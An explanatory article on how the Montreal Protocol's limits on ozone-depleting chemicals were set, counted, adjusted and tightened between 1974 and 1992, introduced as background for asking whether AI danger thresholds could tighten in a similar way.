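# How the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals were tightened, and whether AI danger thresholds could work the same way

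## Ozone-depleting chemicals and how the treaty changes its limits

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty under which 198 parties (197 states and the European Union) limit the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It first required developed countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Over the next three decades the parties replaced this cut with a full phase-out and limited several more families of chemicals. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not destroy ozone but warm the climate. At the parties' meeting in November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

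Some governments and AI developers have since set limits of their own, known as danger thresholds. Each is a stated capability, or an amount of computing used in training, at which a developer must take further precautions or stop. Whether these thresholds could tighten as the ozone limits did depends on what drove the ozone tightening. Part of the answer may lie in the rules the parties follow to revise the treaty, which are hard to understand without some chemistry.

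### What the chemicals do

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it sits in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. With less ozone overhead, more of that radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancers and cataracts, weakens immune systems, and harms crops and marine life.

CFCs are dangerous because they are so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upward for years until hard ultraviolet light splits them and frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a loop:

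Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and may repeat the cycle thousands of times before it ends up in a stable compound. Bromine works the same way but destroys about sixty times as much ozone per atom. It comes from halons, which are fire-extinguishing gases, and from the fumigant methyl bromide. Over Antarctica, icy winter clouds turn the stable chlorine compounds back into reactive ones, and when sunlight returns in spring, most of the ozone at some altitudes disappears within weeks. *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026) gives the usual definition of the "hole" as the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units. That much ozone would form a layer 2.2 millimetres thick at sea-level pressure.

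Delaying cuts has lasting effects because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades, and later cuts cannot remove what has already been released. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about fifty years and CFC-12 of about a hundred. With a lifetime of fifty years, 37 per cent of a tonne released today will still be in the air after fifty years, and 14 per cent after a century. If the world released 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year and put off stopping by ten years, about 906,000 of the extra million tonnes would still be in the air at the end of the decade, and about 333,000 tonnes would remain fifty years later.

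The Antarctic ozone hole is recovering slowly. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), reported that the 2025 hole was one of the least severe in over two decades. The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons on 29 September, about a quarter below the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. This was almost three decades after developed countries stopped making CFCs for their own use. Temperatures and winds over the pole also change the figure from year to year, so a single good season is weak evidence of a trend.

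### How a limit is counted

Because the chemicals differ in how much damage they do, the parties weight each tonne by the substance's ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore scores 1, halon 1301 scores 10, and HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, scores 0.055. HCFC-22 is one of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. It scores low because it contains a hydrogen atom, which allows most of it to be destroyed in the lower atmosphere before it reaches the ozone layer. A thousand tonnes of HCFC-22 count as 55 weighted tonnes, the same as 55 tonnes of CFC-11.

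Under Articles 1 and 3 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by these potentials and adds up the results for each group of chemicals to get its "calculated levels" of production and consumption. Production means the amount made, minus the amount destroyed by approved methods and minus feedstock, the amount used up entirely in making other chemicals. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Each limit is a percentage of a baseline, usually the country's own calculated level in some past year.

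If a country makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, turns 300 of them into plastics, imports 200 and exports 100, its production under the treaty is 700 tonnes and its consumption is 800 tonnes, or 44 weighted tonnes.

Because the limit applies to a group of chemicals, a country can trade one off against another within the group. Under the original CFC limits, giving up three tonnes of CFC-11 allowed five more tonnes of CFC-115, whose ozone-depleting potential is 0.6. Recycled chemicals and the gas inside imported refrigerators do not count toward the limit. The treaty uses "consumption" to mean new supply, which is a poor guide to how much gas leaks out in a given year, because old equipment and foam keep releasing it long after a country's consumption has reached zero.

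### Amendment and adjustment

The parties have two ways to change a limit. One is an amendment, which changes the treaty itself and is required to add a new chemical. The parties adopt amendments under the procedure in the 1985 Vienna Convention, the Protocol's framework treaty, and each amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments* lists five, each named after the city where the parties met: London (1990), Copenhagen (1992), Montreal (1997), Beijing (1999) and Kigali (2016).

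Countries can take years to ratify an amendment. The parties adopted the London Amendment in June 1990, and it entered into force in August 1992. By the end of July 1993, 65 parties had ratified it, according to the UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*. Ten years after the Kigali Amendment on HFCs was adopted, 22 of the 198 parties still had not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*.

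An adjustment is quicker because no state has to ratify it. It changes the schedule of a chemical that the treaty already covers. Under Article 2(9) the parties may adjust the ozone-depleting potentials, the global warming potentials used to count HFCs, and the "scope, amount and timing" of cuts in production and consumption. A proposal must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that considers it. After adoption, the UN Secretary-General notifies every government, and the change becomes binding six months later unless the decision names another date. A new limit can therefore take effect a little over a year after it is proposed.

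The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* shows that the parties have adjusted the treaty at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Legally, an adjustment replaces paragraphs of the treaty. An early one, reprinted in a compendium of treaties by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency, rewrote the CFC schedule to limit consumption to 50 per cent of the 1986 level from January 1995. The current treaty instead sets the limit at 25 per cent from January 1994.

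Article 2(9) has no opt-out. Adjustments "shall be binding on all Parties", including any that spoke or voted against them. The drafters did include an opt-out in Article 4. Under that article, the parties list products that they will not import from countries outside the treaty, and a party that objects to a list need not apply it. A government also cannot attach a reservation to the Protocol when it joins. It can avoid an adjustment only by withdrawing from the treaty, on a year's notice.

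An adjustment can only change a schedule that a state has already accepted, which matters for the chemicals added later. A government that never ratified the Kigali Amendment has no HFC schedule, so faster HFC cuts would not apply to it.

### Votes, and the direction of change

The parties must try for consensus first and may vote only as a last resort. Under the original 1987 rule, a decision needed two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers acting together could block an adjustment. The London Amendment dropped the consumption requirement. A decision now needs two-thirds of the votes overall, a majority among the Article 5 parties, and a majority among the rest. Article 5 parties are developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head of the chemicals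 the treaty first controlled, and they have later deadlines. About fifty parties fall outside that group, so some twenty-five developed countries could stop an adjustment that everyone else wanted. Developing countries can do the same if most of them object.

Article 2(9) allows limits to be loosened as well as tightened, since it refers to "adjustments and reductions" and does not confine the parties to reductions. The negotiators of 1987 had clearly considered that the parties might want to back out of a cut. In the original text, reprinted by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), the 50 per cent cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, with two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

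The parties could loosen the limits less visibly by lowering a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. A developed country's HCFC baseline is its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, both in weighted tonnes. For a country that used 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs that year, the CFC part is 280 weighted tonnes, which allows about 5,100 actual tonnes of HCFC-22. If the parties halved the potential of HCFC-22, the same 280 would allow about 10,200 tonnes, without any change to the percentages in the schedule.

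In 2018 the parties used an adjustment to loosen a schedule by widening the list of uses that an allowance covers. Developed countries already had a small HCFC allowance for servicing old cooling equipment in the 2020s, and the parties extended it to fire-protection equipment, solvents for rocket engines and a spray for treating burns. These uses are tiny, and the adjustment did not raise the ceiling on the allowance.

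By July 2026 the parties had never put any question to a vote, though they came close that month. *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which reports on treaty negotiations, describes how the Eastern European states could not agree on a candidate for the committee that reviews compliance. The treaty's executive secretary, Megumi Seki, said she hoped for consensus because a vote "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol". After nearly an hour of last-minute talks those states settled on Azerbaijan, and the meeting approved the full slate of candidates by acclamation.

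Nobody has used the voting rule, so its effect is hard to judge. It may still matter, since a government that holds out knows that the others could outvote it and that it would then be bound. But without any votes, it is hard to judge how often this possibility changed a government's position. In every adjustment so far, whether it tightened or loosened a limit, all the parties in the room consented or at least stayed silent.

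### The assessment panels

Under Article 2(9), the parties act on the basis of expert assessments, which Article 6 requires. Beginning in 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties must review the control measures against the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They convene panels of experts at least a year before each review, and the panels report within a year of being convened.

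Three panels carry out the assessments. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the chemicals in the air. NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, hosts the panel's newest report, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), for sponsors including NASA and the World Meteorological Organization. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what extra ultraviolet light does to people and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers which substitutes exist, what they can be used for and how much they cost. It is the largest panel, with 19 members, more than 150 volunteer experts and five specialist committees.

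The panels do not set limits. In July 2026 the technology panel described itself to delegates as "policy neutral", and the parties are free to ignore its reports. The panel has influence because it reports on practical questions, such as whether a substitute for a chemical is on sale. A delegate who argues that industry cannot manage without the chemical has to respond to a report written partly by people from that industry. The panel's work depends on volunteers and is under strain. IISD noted that many panel members had served for well over a decade, that a generational change was coming, and that some experts struggled to get their governments to pay for travel.

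Under Article 2(11), any party may take stricter measures than the treaty requires without waiting for the panels or the other parties. If a country bans a chemical early, its example becomes evidence for the next assessment that a ban is possible.

### How a limit tightens or loosens

A limit can tighten through an earlier date, a deeper cut or wider coverage. It can loosen in more ways, and some of them don't change the treaty text.

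| Way | Meaning | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening: date | The same cut falls due earlier | Developed countries' CFC phase-out moved from 2000 to 1996 |
| Tightening: depth | The cut is larger | The CFC cut grew from 50 to 100 per cent |
| Tightening: coverage | More chemicals, uses or countries fall under a limit | HFCs joined in 2016 |
| Loosening: text | The parties rewrite a schedule to permit more | New permitted uses for HCFCs in 2018 |
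| Loosening: exemption | The parties let a named use go on after the phase-out date | "Critical uses" of methyl bromide |
| Loosening: tail | A small allowance outlives the phase-out, mainly to service old equipment | HCFCs in developed countries, 0.5 per cent of baseline a year until 2030 |
| Loosening: evasion | Someone produces or emits more than governments report | Suspected where measurements of the air exceed reported emissions |
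| Loosening: underfunding | Developing countries get too little money to meet their deadlines | Disputed for 2027–2029 |

Developing countries must end HCFC use in 2030 but may keep a servicing allowance that averages 2.5 per cent of baseline a year until 2040. Because the average runs over the whole decade, a country could use its entire allowance, a quarter of one year's baseline, across 2030 and 2031 and still comply if it used nothing afterwards. In July 2025 delegates agreed to leave this allowance unchanged.

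Under Article 5, underfunding can also, in effect, suspend a limit without any change to the treaty's text. Developed countries pay the extra costs of compliance in developing countries through the Multilateral Fund, and the treaty makes developing countries' ability to comply depend on that money. A developing country that has tried to comply but failed for lack of funding may notify the Secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance procedures against it until the parties have met and considered the case.

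Whether a given sum falls short is debatable. The technology panel's task force estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.28 to $1.76 billion. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties agreed on $695 million in November 2026, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Donor governments had objected that the estimate assumed countries would use as much as the treaty allows, when many use less. The leftover money gives some support to that objection.

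Evasion is even harder to establish. At their November meeting, the parties also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Scientists measure more of it in the atmosphere than governments' reports can account for. Illegal venting, bad bookkeeping or faulty estimates could each explain the gap.

Some ozone-depleting chemicals reach the air because no limit ever applied to them. Among the controlled chemicals, the largest such case is feedstock, whose use has grown since 2020, mostly because manufacturers of fluorinated plastics want more HCFC-22. The treaty also does not cover nitrous oxide, which destroys ozone and comes largely from farming. Lesotho, which calls nitrous oxide the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting substance, asked for a scientific and technical assessment of it in July 2026. After several Gulf states objected that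 countries already had enough to do, Lesotho withdrew the proposal so that African governments could discuss it further.

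## The first schedule, 1974 to 1987

### The warning and the aerosol bans

The idea that CFCs threaten the ozone layer dates from 1974, according to *Ozone Timeline*, a chronology by the UN Environment Programme, which later hosted the treaty talks. That year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a calculation in *Nature*, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. They had looked for processes that remove CFCs from the air and found almost none in the lower atmosphere. Rain does not wash the gases out because they barely dissolve in water, and the two chemists estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years.

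Slow removal leads to a large build-up. If factories release E tonnes a year and the gas lasts τ years on average, the amount in the air rises until it reaches E × τ tonnes, when yearly losses equal yearly releases. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of production. With lifetimes of 40 to 150 years, it would eventually hold 8 to 30 times as much, close to the 10-to-30-fold rise that Molina and Rowland published. Halving the releases would only halve the final amount, leaving it at least four times the 1974 level. Molina and Rowland added that the gases take time to rise, so ozone loss would keep growing for a while even after a cut.

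Their calculation covered only reactions between gases, and they wrote that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on particles in the stratosphere. The Antarctic ozone hole later turned out to depend on such reactions.

Spray cans were the easiest target. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, reports that consumers in North America and Scandinavia boycotted CFC aerosols and that several governments then banned or restricted them. In the United States, Congress added an ozone section to the Clean Air Act in 1977, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC aerosols in 1978, according to a June 1987 memo to President Reagan from the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee.

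Total emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals grew steadily until 1975 and then stayed level until 1984. Andersen and colleagues explain that aerosol use kept falling during the plateau, while producers made up the lost sales by promoting new uses, such as CFC-113 in electronics and aerospace. A ban on one product had left manufacturers free to sell the same chemicals for other uses, and emissions rose fast from 1985 to 1987.

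Meanwhile, forecasts of ozone loss kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, estimated that the world would eventually lose about 16 per cent of its ozone if releases continued. Its next report, in March 1982, lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 per cent, according to a chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and by 1984 it was down to 2 to 4 per cent. The chemistry of the stratosphere involves many linked reactions, and the estimate changed each time laboratories remeasured the speed of one. Opponents of controls could reasonably ask why governments should act on a number that had fallen so far in five years.

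### Vienna and the ozone hole

UNEP's governing council adopted a plan for research and monitoring in 1977, and talks on a treaty followed. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on the history by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes how the talks stalled over controls. The United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols. The European Community offered a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use and preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side was asking the rest of the world to adopt roughly what it had already done at home. European producers also had spare capacity, so a cap would have left them room to grow.

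The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 therefore required no cuts. It committed governments to research, monitoring and the exchange of information, and provided a framework for later protocols. A US government paper on ratification, obtained by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, states that agreement on controls had not been possible.

At the last moment the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution. It set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol, and authorised UNEP to reopen negotiations and to hold a workshop beforehand on the causes of ozone loss and the costs of controls. European industry opposed the resolution, and many governments were lukewarm.

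In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Shigeru Chubachi had reported unusually low readings from a Japanese station the year before, but his report drew little notice. Governments had thus set the 1987 deadline before most of them had heard of the Antarctic ozone hole, though its discovery surely made the deadline easier to keep.

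### What was known in September 1987

By the time delegates met in Montreal, scientists broadly agreed that CFCs were accumulating in the atmosphere and that chlorine could destroy ozone. They also agreed that Antarctic ozone was collapsing every spring, but not on the cause.

Two research groups had argued in June 1986 that chlorine was reacting on the surfaces of polar clouds. Other scientists thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that attacked ozone. Cutting CFCs would not have closed the hole if winds or solar activity had caused it. An American expedition flew instruments into the hole in August and September 1987 to find the cause. Its finding that chlorine was the main cause came out in October, after the signing, and a scientific conference confirmed it in November, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of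 Interest*.

Some later accounts blur this order. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits the 1985 paper with finding that CFCs were to blame. Andersen and colleagues, who also admire the treaty, write more accurately that Farman "confidently speculated" about the cause.

The forecasts did not include the ozone hole. Modellers had worked mostly with reactions between gases, and no such model produced a loss of a third of the ozone over Antarctica in one season. A sceptic could say that the science was unsettled, and a supporter of cuts could answer that the models had missed the largest loss ever observed and might underestimate losses elsewhere. No one had yet established that ozone was thinning over the populated parts of the world.

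The treaty's wording fits this state of knowledge. In the preamble the parties recognised that emissions "can" significantly deplete ozone and resolved to take "precautionary measures". Reagan's instructions to his negotiators likewise concerned chemicals "believed capable of future depletion". Jehn, who summarises a 2019 study of the treaty by Albrecht and Parker, treats the hole as the event that created urgency. It may have done so politically, but the written case for the cuts still rested on the older theory.

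### Bargaining over the cut

Secretary of State George Shultz named Benedick chief negotiator in the summer of 1986, more than a year before the treaty was signed. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) counts this early appointment as an advantage. By September the main American industry lobby and DuPont had accepted some limit on CFCs. When talks resumed in Geneva in December, the United States proposed a cut of 95 per cent.

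Canada, the Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand also wanted deep reductions. Jehn lists Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, all large producers, among the countries that resisted, along with many developing countries that did not want to lose the chance to use CFCs later. Delegates also disagreed about what to limit and how. Some wanted percentage cuts and others a fixed ceiling, and some wanted to restrict use but not manufacture. The treaty limited both production and consumption to a percentage of past levels, which was a cap like the one the Europeans had asked for, but one that fell over time.

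American officials disagreed about what position to take. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a White House fellow on the Domestic Policy Council's staff, argued for a freeze and asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified cuts. In April the United States lowered its proposed cut from 95 to 50 per cent. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments then tried to remove the second stage of the reduction, which would have left a cut of 20 per cent. The State Department and the EPA replied that a treaty with only a 20 per cent cut would be in some ways worse than no treaty, because governments would wrongly believe they had dealt with the problem.

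Shultz also had an economic argument for a treaty. If the talks failed, he expected the courts to force the EPA to cut American production alone, leaving American firms with costs their competitors would avoid. The Senate was pushing the same way, having voted 80 to 2 for a prompt, automatic reduction of at least 50 per cent, according to a briefing paper released by the National Security Archive.

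Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he didn't "have the answers". Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported. Benedick credited the decision to Shultz's private interventions. The Archive adds that the president's economists had judged the cuts worth their cost, and that the conservative wing of the administration was weak that month because of the Iran-Contra hearings. It says that what happened in those six days is still not fully clear.

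The White House (1987) then instructed its negotiators to seek a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20 per cent cut four years after the treaty took effect, and a further 30 per cent cut at about eight years. Both cuts would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to reverse them. The White House also told the negotiators that they need not seek credit for the 1978 aerosol ban.

The treaty gave no such credit, which put countries that had acted early at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries each used 100 tonnes in the 1970s, and by 1986 one had cut its use to 70 by banning aerosols while the other still used 100. A 50 per cent cut from 1986 levels would limit the first country to 35 tonnes and the second to 50. The second could also meet much of its obligation by banning aerosols, the cheapest step, which the first had already taken.

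### The schedule of 1987

Fifty-five states and the European Community took part in the Montreal conference of 14–16 September 1987, and the Community and 24 of the states signed the protocol on the last day. It limited five CFCs (11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons (1211, 1301 and 2402). In an oral history of American diplomats collected by ADST, the official who negotiated the control measures recalled that halons were used mainly to put out fires, especially in aircraft cockpits. The conference's copy of the adopted *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists the ozone-depleting potential of halon 2402 as "to be determined", so delegates agreed to limit the chemical before they had agreed how harmful it was.

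Each percentage in the schedule refers to the country's own level in 1986, or, for a developing country, to a later baseline.

| Limit | Starts | Consumption | Production, with extra allowance | Starts in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC freeze | 1 July 1989 | 100% | 110% | 1 July 1999 |
| CFC cut of 20 per cent | 1 July 1993 | 80% | 90% | 1 July 2003 |
| CFC cut of 50 per cent | 1 July 1998 | 50% | 65% | 1 July 2008 |
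| Halon freeze | 1 January 1992 | 100% | 110% | 1 January 2002 |

Parties could use the extra production only to supply the basic needs of developing countries or to save money by shifting output between factories. A country that made 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could thus still make 65,000 a year after July 1998, but it could consume no more than half of what it had in 1986.

Two other clauses accommodated particular governments. Members of the European Community could meet the consumption limits jointly, so one member could use more if another used less, provided that all of them and the Community itself joined the treaty. Countries with CFC plants already under construction or contract could add those plants' output to their 1986 baseline if national legislation had provided for the plants before 1987. This suited the Soviet Union, which had new plants in its five-year plan.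 A country that used this clause had to finish the plants by the end of 1990 and keep its consumption at or below 0.5 kilograms per person.

### The default for the 50 per cent step

The 50 per cent step was the hardest part to agree, and negotiators argued as much about procedure as about size. An American options paper released by the National Security Archive records that the European Community and Japan wanted the last 30 percentage points of the cut to happen only if a majority voted for them. Canada and its allies wanted a "semi-automatic" cut. The paper describes the Soviet Union as leaning towards the semi-automatic cut, but the Archive's summary lists it among the opponents of any second stage. The Soviet position may have changed.

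The negotiators chose the automatic version of the 50 per cent limit. Under Article 2(4) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the limit would apply unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, accounting for at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption of the CFCs, decided otherwise.

The clause requires opponents of the cut to gather the votes to stop it. Suppose 30 parties vote, 12 for the cut and 18 against. Under the rule that the Community and Japan preferred, the cut fails. Under Article 2(4) it goes ahead, because cancelling it takes 20 votes. Even if 20 parties voted to cancel, the cut would stand if they held only 60 per cent of consumption. Its supporters therefore needed just over a third of either the votes or consumption, and if nobody called for a decision, the cut would go ahead without a vote. The United States was the largest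 single consumer and would have needed few partners to keep the cut in place.

The default also mattered to companies. The White House wanted the schedule to "spur industry to develop substitutes", and a chemical firm deciding in 1988 whether to build a plant for a substitute had to guess the size of the market in 1998. The firm could sensibly have waited if the cut had still needed a vote of approval, but because the cut was already in the treaty, carrying on as before meant betting that a large coalition would form to cancel it. A default like this can also lock in a mistake, which is presumably why the parties were to consider the expert assessments when deciding whether to cancel.

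Supporters accepted a later date in exchange for making the extra 30 per cent cut the default. A draft circulated in June 1987 had scheduled that cut for six years after the treaty took effect if the parties reaffirmed it, or eight years after. The final date was nine and a half years after. The 20 per cent cut was firmer than Washington had asked for, because the parties could cancel only the step to 50 per cent.

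A group of large users might have tried to postpone the 50 per cent step through Article 2(9), the general power to adjust limits, which needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties, representing only half of consumption. Lawyers usually let a specific rule override a general one, so the attempt would probably have failed. Nobody tried, and the parties replaced the whole CFC schedule in 1990, eight years before the default would have taken effect, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would have worked.

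### Who had to join, and on what terms

The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations, together accounting for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it by then and the Vienna Convention was in force. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after these conditions were met. The two-thirds requirement protected governments that joined early from being bound while most of their competitors were free. It also let countries with just over a third of consumption delay the treaty by staying out.

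The U.S. Department of State told its embassies to press host governments to join before the end of 1988. Mexico ratified first, on 31 March 1988, and the United States followed on 21 April. The Community and seven of its members deposited their ratifications on 16 December, about two weeks before the deadline, and the treaty took effect on time.

Article 4 restricted trade with countries that stayed out of the treaty. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. Developed countries still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. A developed country that made 80 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would have counted 60 tonnes as its consumption before 1993 and 80 afterwards, so the exports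 then counted against its own limit.

Within three years, the parties were to draw up the list of banned products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Within five years, they would decide whether it was feasible to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. They also promised not to give new subsidies or export credits for equipment that would help non-parties make the chemicals. The parties could exempt a country outside the treaty from the import bans if they found that it was complying anyway.

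Without such rules, a factory could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold its output back to the parties, and total production might not have fallen. The White House had asked for trade limits so that no country could "profit from not participating". At the close of the conference, the Soviet delegate objected that parties should be able to honour their existing supply commitments, and asked for corrections at the first meeting of the parties.

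Developing countries that qualified under Article 5 could delay each limit by ten years. In the meantime, their consumption could grow up to the qualifying ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person. Their later cuts would be measured from their average for 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country of 100 million people could therefore build up to 30,000 weighted tonnes a year before any percentage cut applied, even if it had started at 5,000. The White House had been willing to accept a grace period up to 2000, but the treaty delayed the 50 per cent cut until 2008.

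China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them, so the ceiling would have let their use grow to some 570,000 tonnes a year, about 70 per cent of world output of the two main CFCs in 1972. China attended the conference but did not sign, and India sent only an observer. For countries that did join, the other parties agreed to "facilitate" access to substitutes, aid and credit, but did not name a sum or say who would pay.

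## From a half cut to a full phase-out, 1988 to 1992

### The flights into the ozone hole

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an American expedition was flying NASA's ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, over Antarctica. The plane cruised at about 18 kilometres, inside the layer that was losing most of its ozone. Its instruments measured ozone and chlorine monoxide (ClO), which forms in the first step of chlorine's attack on ozone, so a high ClO reading means that active chlorine is present.

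Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, analysed the flights of 23 August to 22 September 1987. Inside the ring of winds that circles the pole in winter, ClO reached about 800 parts per trillion, around a hundred times its normal level. In August the air there had lost about 15 per cent of its ozone, and by late September it had lost about three-quarters.

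The ClO was high first, and the ozone then disappeared in the same region. This order is good evidence that the ClO caused the loss. If air rich in ClO had simply lain beside air rich in ozone, the contrast would have been there from the first flight. The aircraft also measured nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from the ground. The air in the hole held little of it, whereas winds lifting air from below, the rival explanation for the loss, would have brought plenty.

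The chemistry also had to be fast enough. The loop that Molina and Rowland had described needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at 18 kilometres. Anderson, Brune and Lloyd, in *Kinetics of O3 destruction by ClO and BrO within the Antarctic vortex*, found that another loop did most of the damage between 14 and 18.3 kilometres. It starts when two ClO molecules join:

ClO + ClO → ClOOCl
ClOOCl + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
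2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

Each turn of the cycle converts two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen. The first step limits the cycle's speed. Because that step needs two ClO molecules, its rate rises with the square of their concentration, so a hundred times as much ClO makes it ten thousand times as fast. The same group's later review, *Free radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (1991), lists the comparison between measured and predicted rates of ozone loss as one of three lines of evidence linking CFCs to the hole.

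The flights settled the argument about Antarctica, but few people live under the hole. It was harder to tell whether ozone was also thinning over Europe and North America, because any loss there was much smaller.

### The Ozone Trends Panel

In 1985 a British report described the Antarctic ozone hole, and satellite data were said to show that ozone was falling by about 1 per cent a year worldwide. In October 1986 NASA and four other bodies, including UNEP and WMO, formed the Ozone Trends Panel to check both findings. Watson, Albritton and colleagues explain in the *Introduction* to the panel's report that most earlier reviews had summarised published papers. For this one, more than 100 scientists re-examined the instruments and reanalysed nearly all the satellite and ground data.

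The panel rejected the satellite claim. The satellite instruments used a plate that diffused sunlight, and the plate degraded in space at a rate nobody could measure separately. Earlier researchers had assumed a rate, and the panel concluded that they had mistaken some of the plate's wear for ozone loss.

The panel then turned to the Dobson instruments, a network of ground stations that measure the total ozone overhead. Ozone rises and falls naturally with the eleven-year solar cycle and with equatorial winds that reverse about every two years, so the scientists first removed both effects. They then found a loss of 1.7 to 3.0 per cent between 1969 and 1986 at latitudes 30 to 64 degrees north, a band that includes most of Europe and the United States. In winter the loss was 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, while the models had predicted only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent.

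The panel wrote that rising trace gases, mainly CFCs, might explain the northern losses "wholly, or in part". It said the Dobson records were too sparse to show any trend in the tropics or in the southern hemisphere outside Antarctica. Because the panel had rejected the most alarming figure in circulation, it was hard to accuse of exaggeration when it reported on 15 March 1988 that the models had underestimated the loss.

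Scientists meeting in the Netherlands that October confirmed the finding, according to NJIT. UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) combined the work of the first four expert panels convened under the treaty. It put the northern winter loss at 3 to 5.5 per cent between 1969 and 1988 and found no known natural process that could account for it.

### Why the sums pointed to zero

Measurements showed that ozone was already thinning. How far to cut ozone-depleting chemicals depended on a separate calculation of chlorine loading, the total chlorine in the air from all gases. In 1989 it was about 3 parts per billion.

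Molina and Rowland's figures had already implied that a half cut could not stop the rise, and the example of a single gas shows how large a cut would be needed. Suppose a gas has a lifetime of 100 years, like CFC-12, and the air already holds 20 years' worth of current releases. One per cent of that stock breaks down each year, which equals a fifth of a year's releases, so the stock grows by the other four-fifths. After a 50 per cent cut, half a year's worth still enters the air each year and at first only a fifth breaks down, so the stock keeps growing until it reaches two and a half times its starting size. Holding it steady would take a cut of 80 per cent. In 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from building up, so the negotiators in Montreal had reason to know that 50 per cent would not.

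Holding chlorine steady would not have closed the ozone hole either. The hole appeared in the late 1970s, when chlorine passed 1.5 to 2 parts per billion, and UNEP expected it to return every spring until chlorine fell back to that level. In the example, each year of delay takes about five years to undo, because one more year of full releases adds a twentieth to the stock, which then shrinks by only a hundredth a year. UNEP's experts also arrived at about five years for chlorine as a whole.

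They also compared five sets of controls, assuming that every country took part:

| Controls | Chlorine in 2050, parts per billion |
|---|---|
| The 1987 limits | about 8 |
| CFCs phased out by 2000 | about 6 |
| The same, with methyl chloroform frozen at its 1986 level | about 4.5 |
| CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform all phased out | about 3.5 |
| The same, with fewer and weaker HCFCs as substitutes | just under 3 |

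The 1987 treaty had left out the industrial chemicals carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Methyl chloroform was a cheap solvent. Carbon tetrachloride was mainly a raw material for making CFCs, although some countries also used it as a solvent or in pesticides. Ending CFCs alone would still have let chlorine levels double. In the projections for 2050, freezing methyl chloroform lowered chlorine nearly as much as moving from a half cut in CFCs to a full phase-out.

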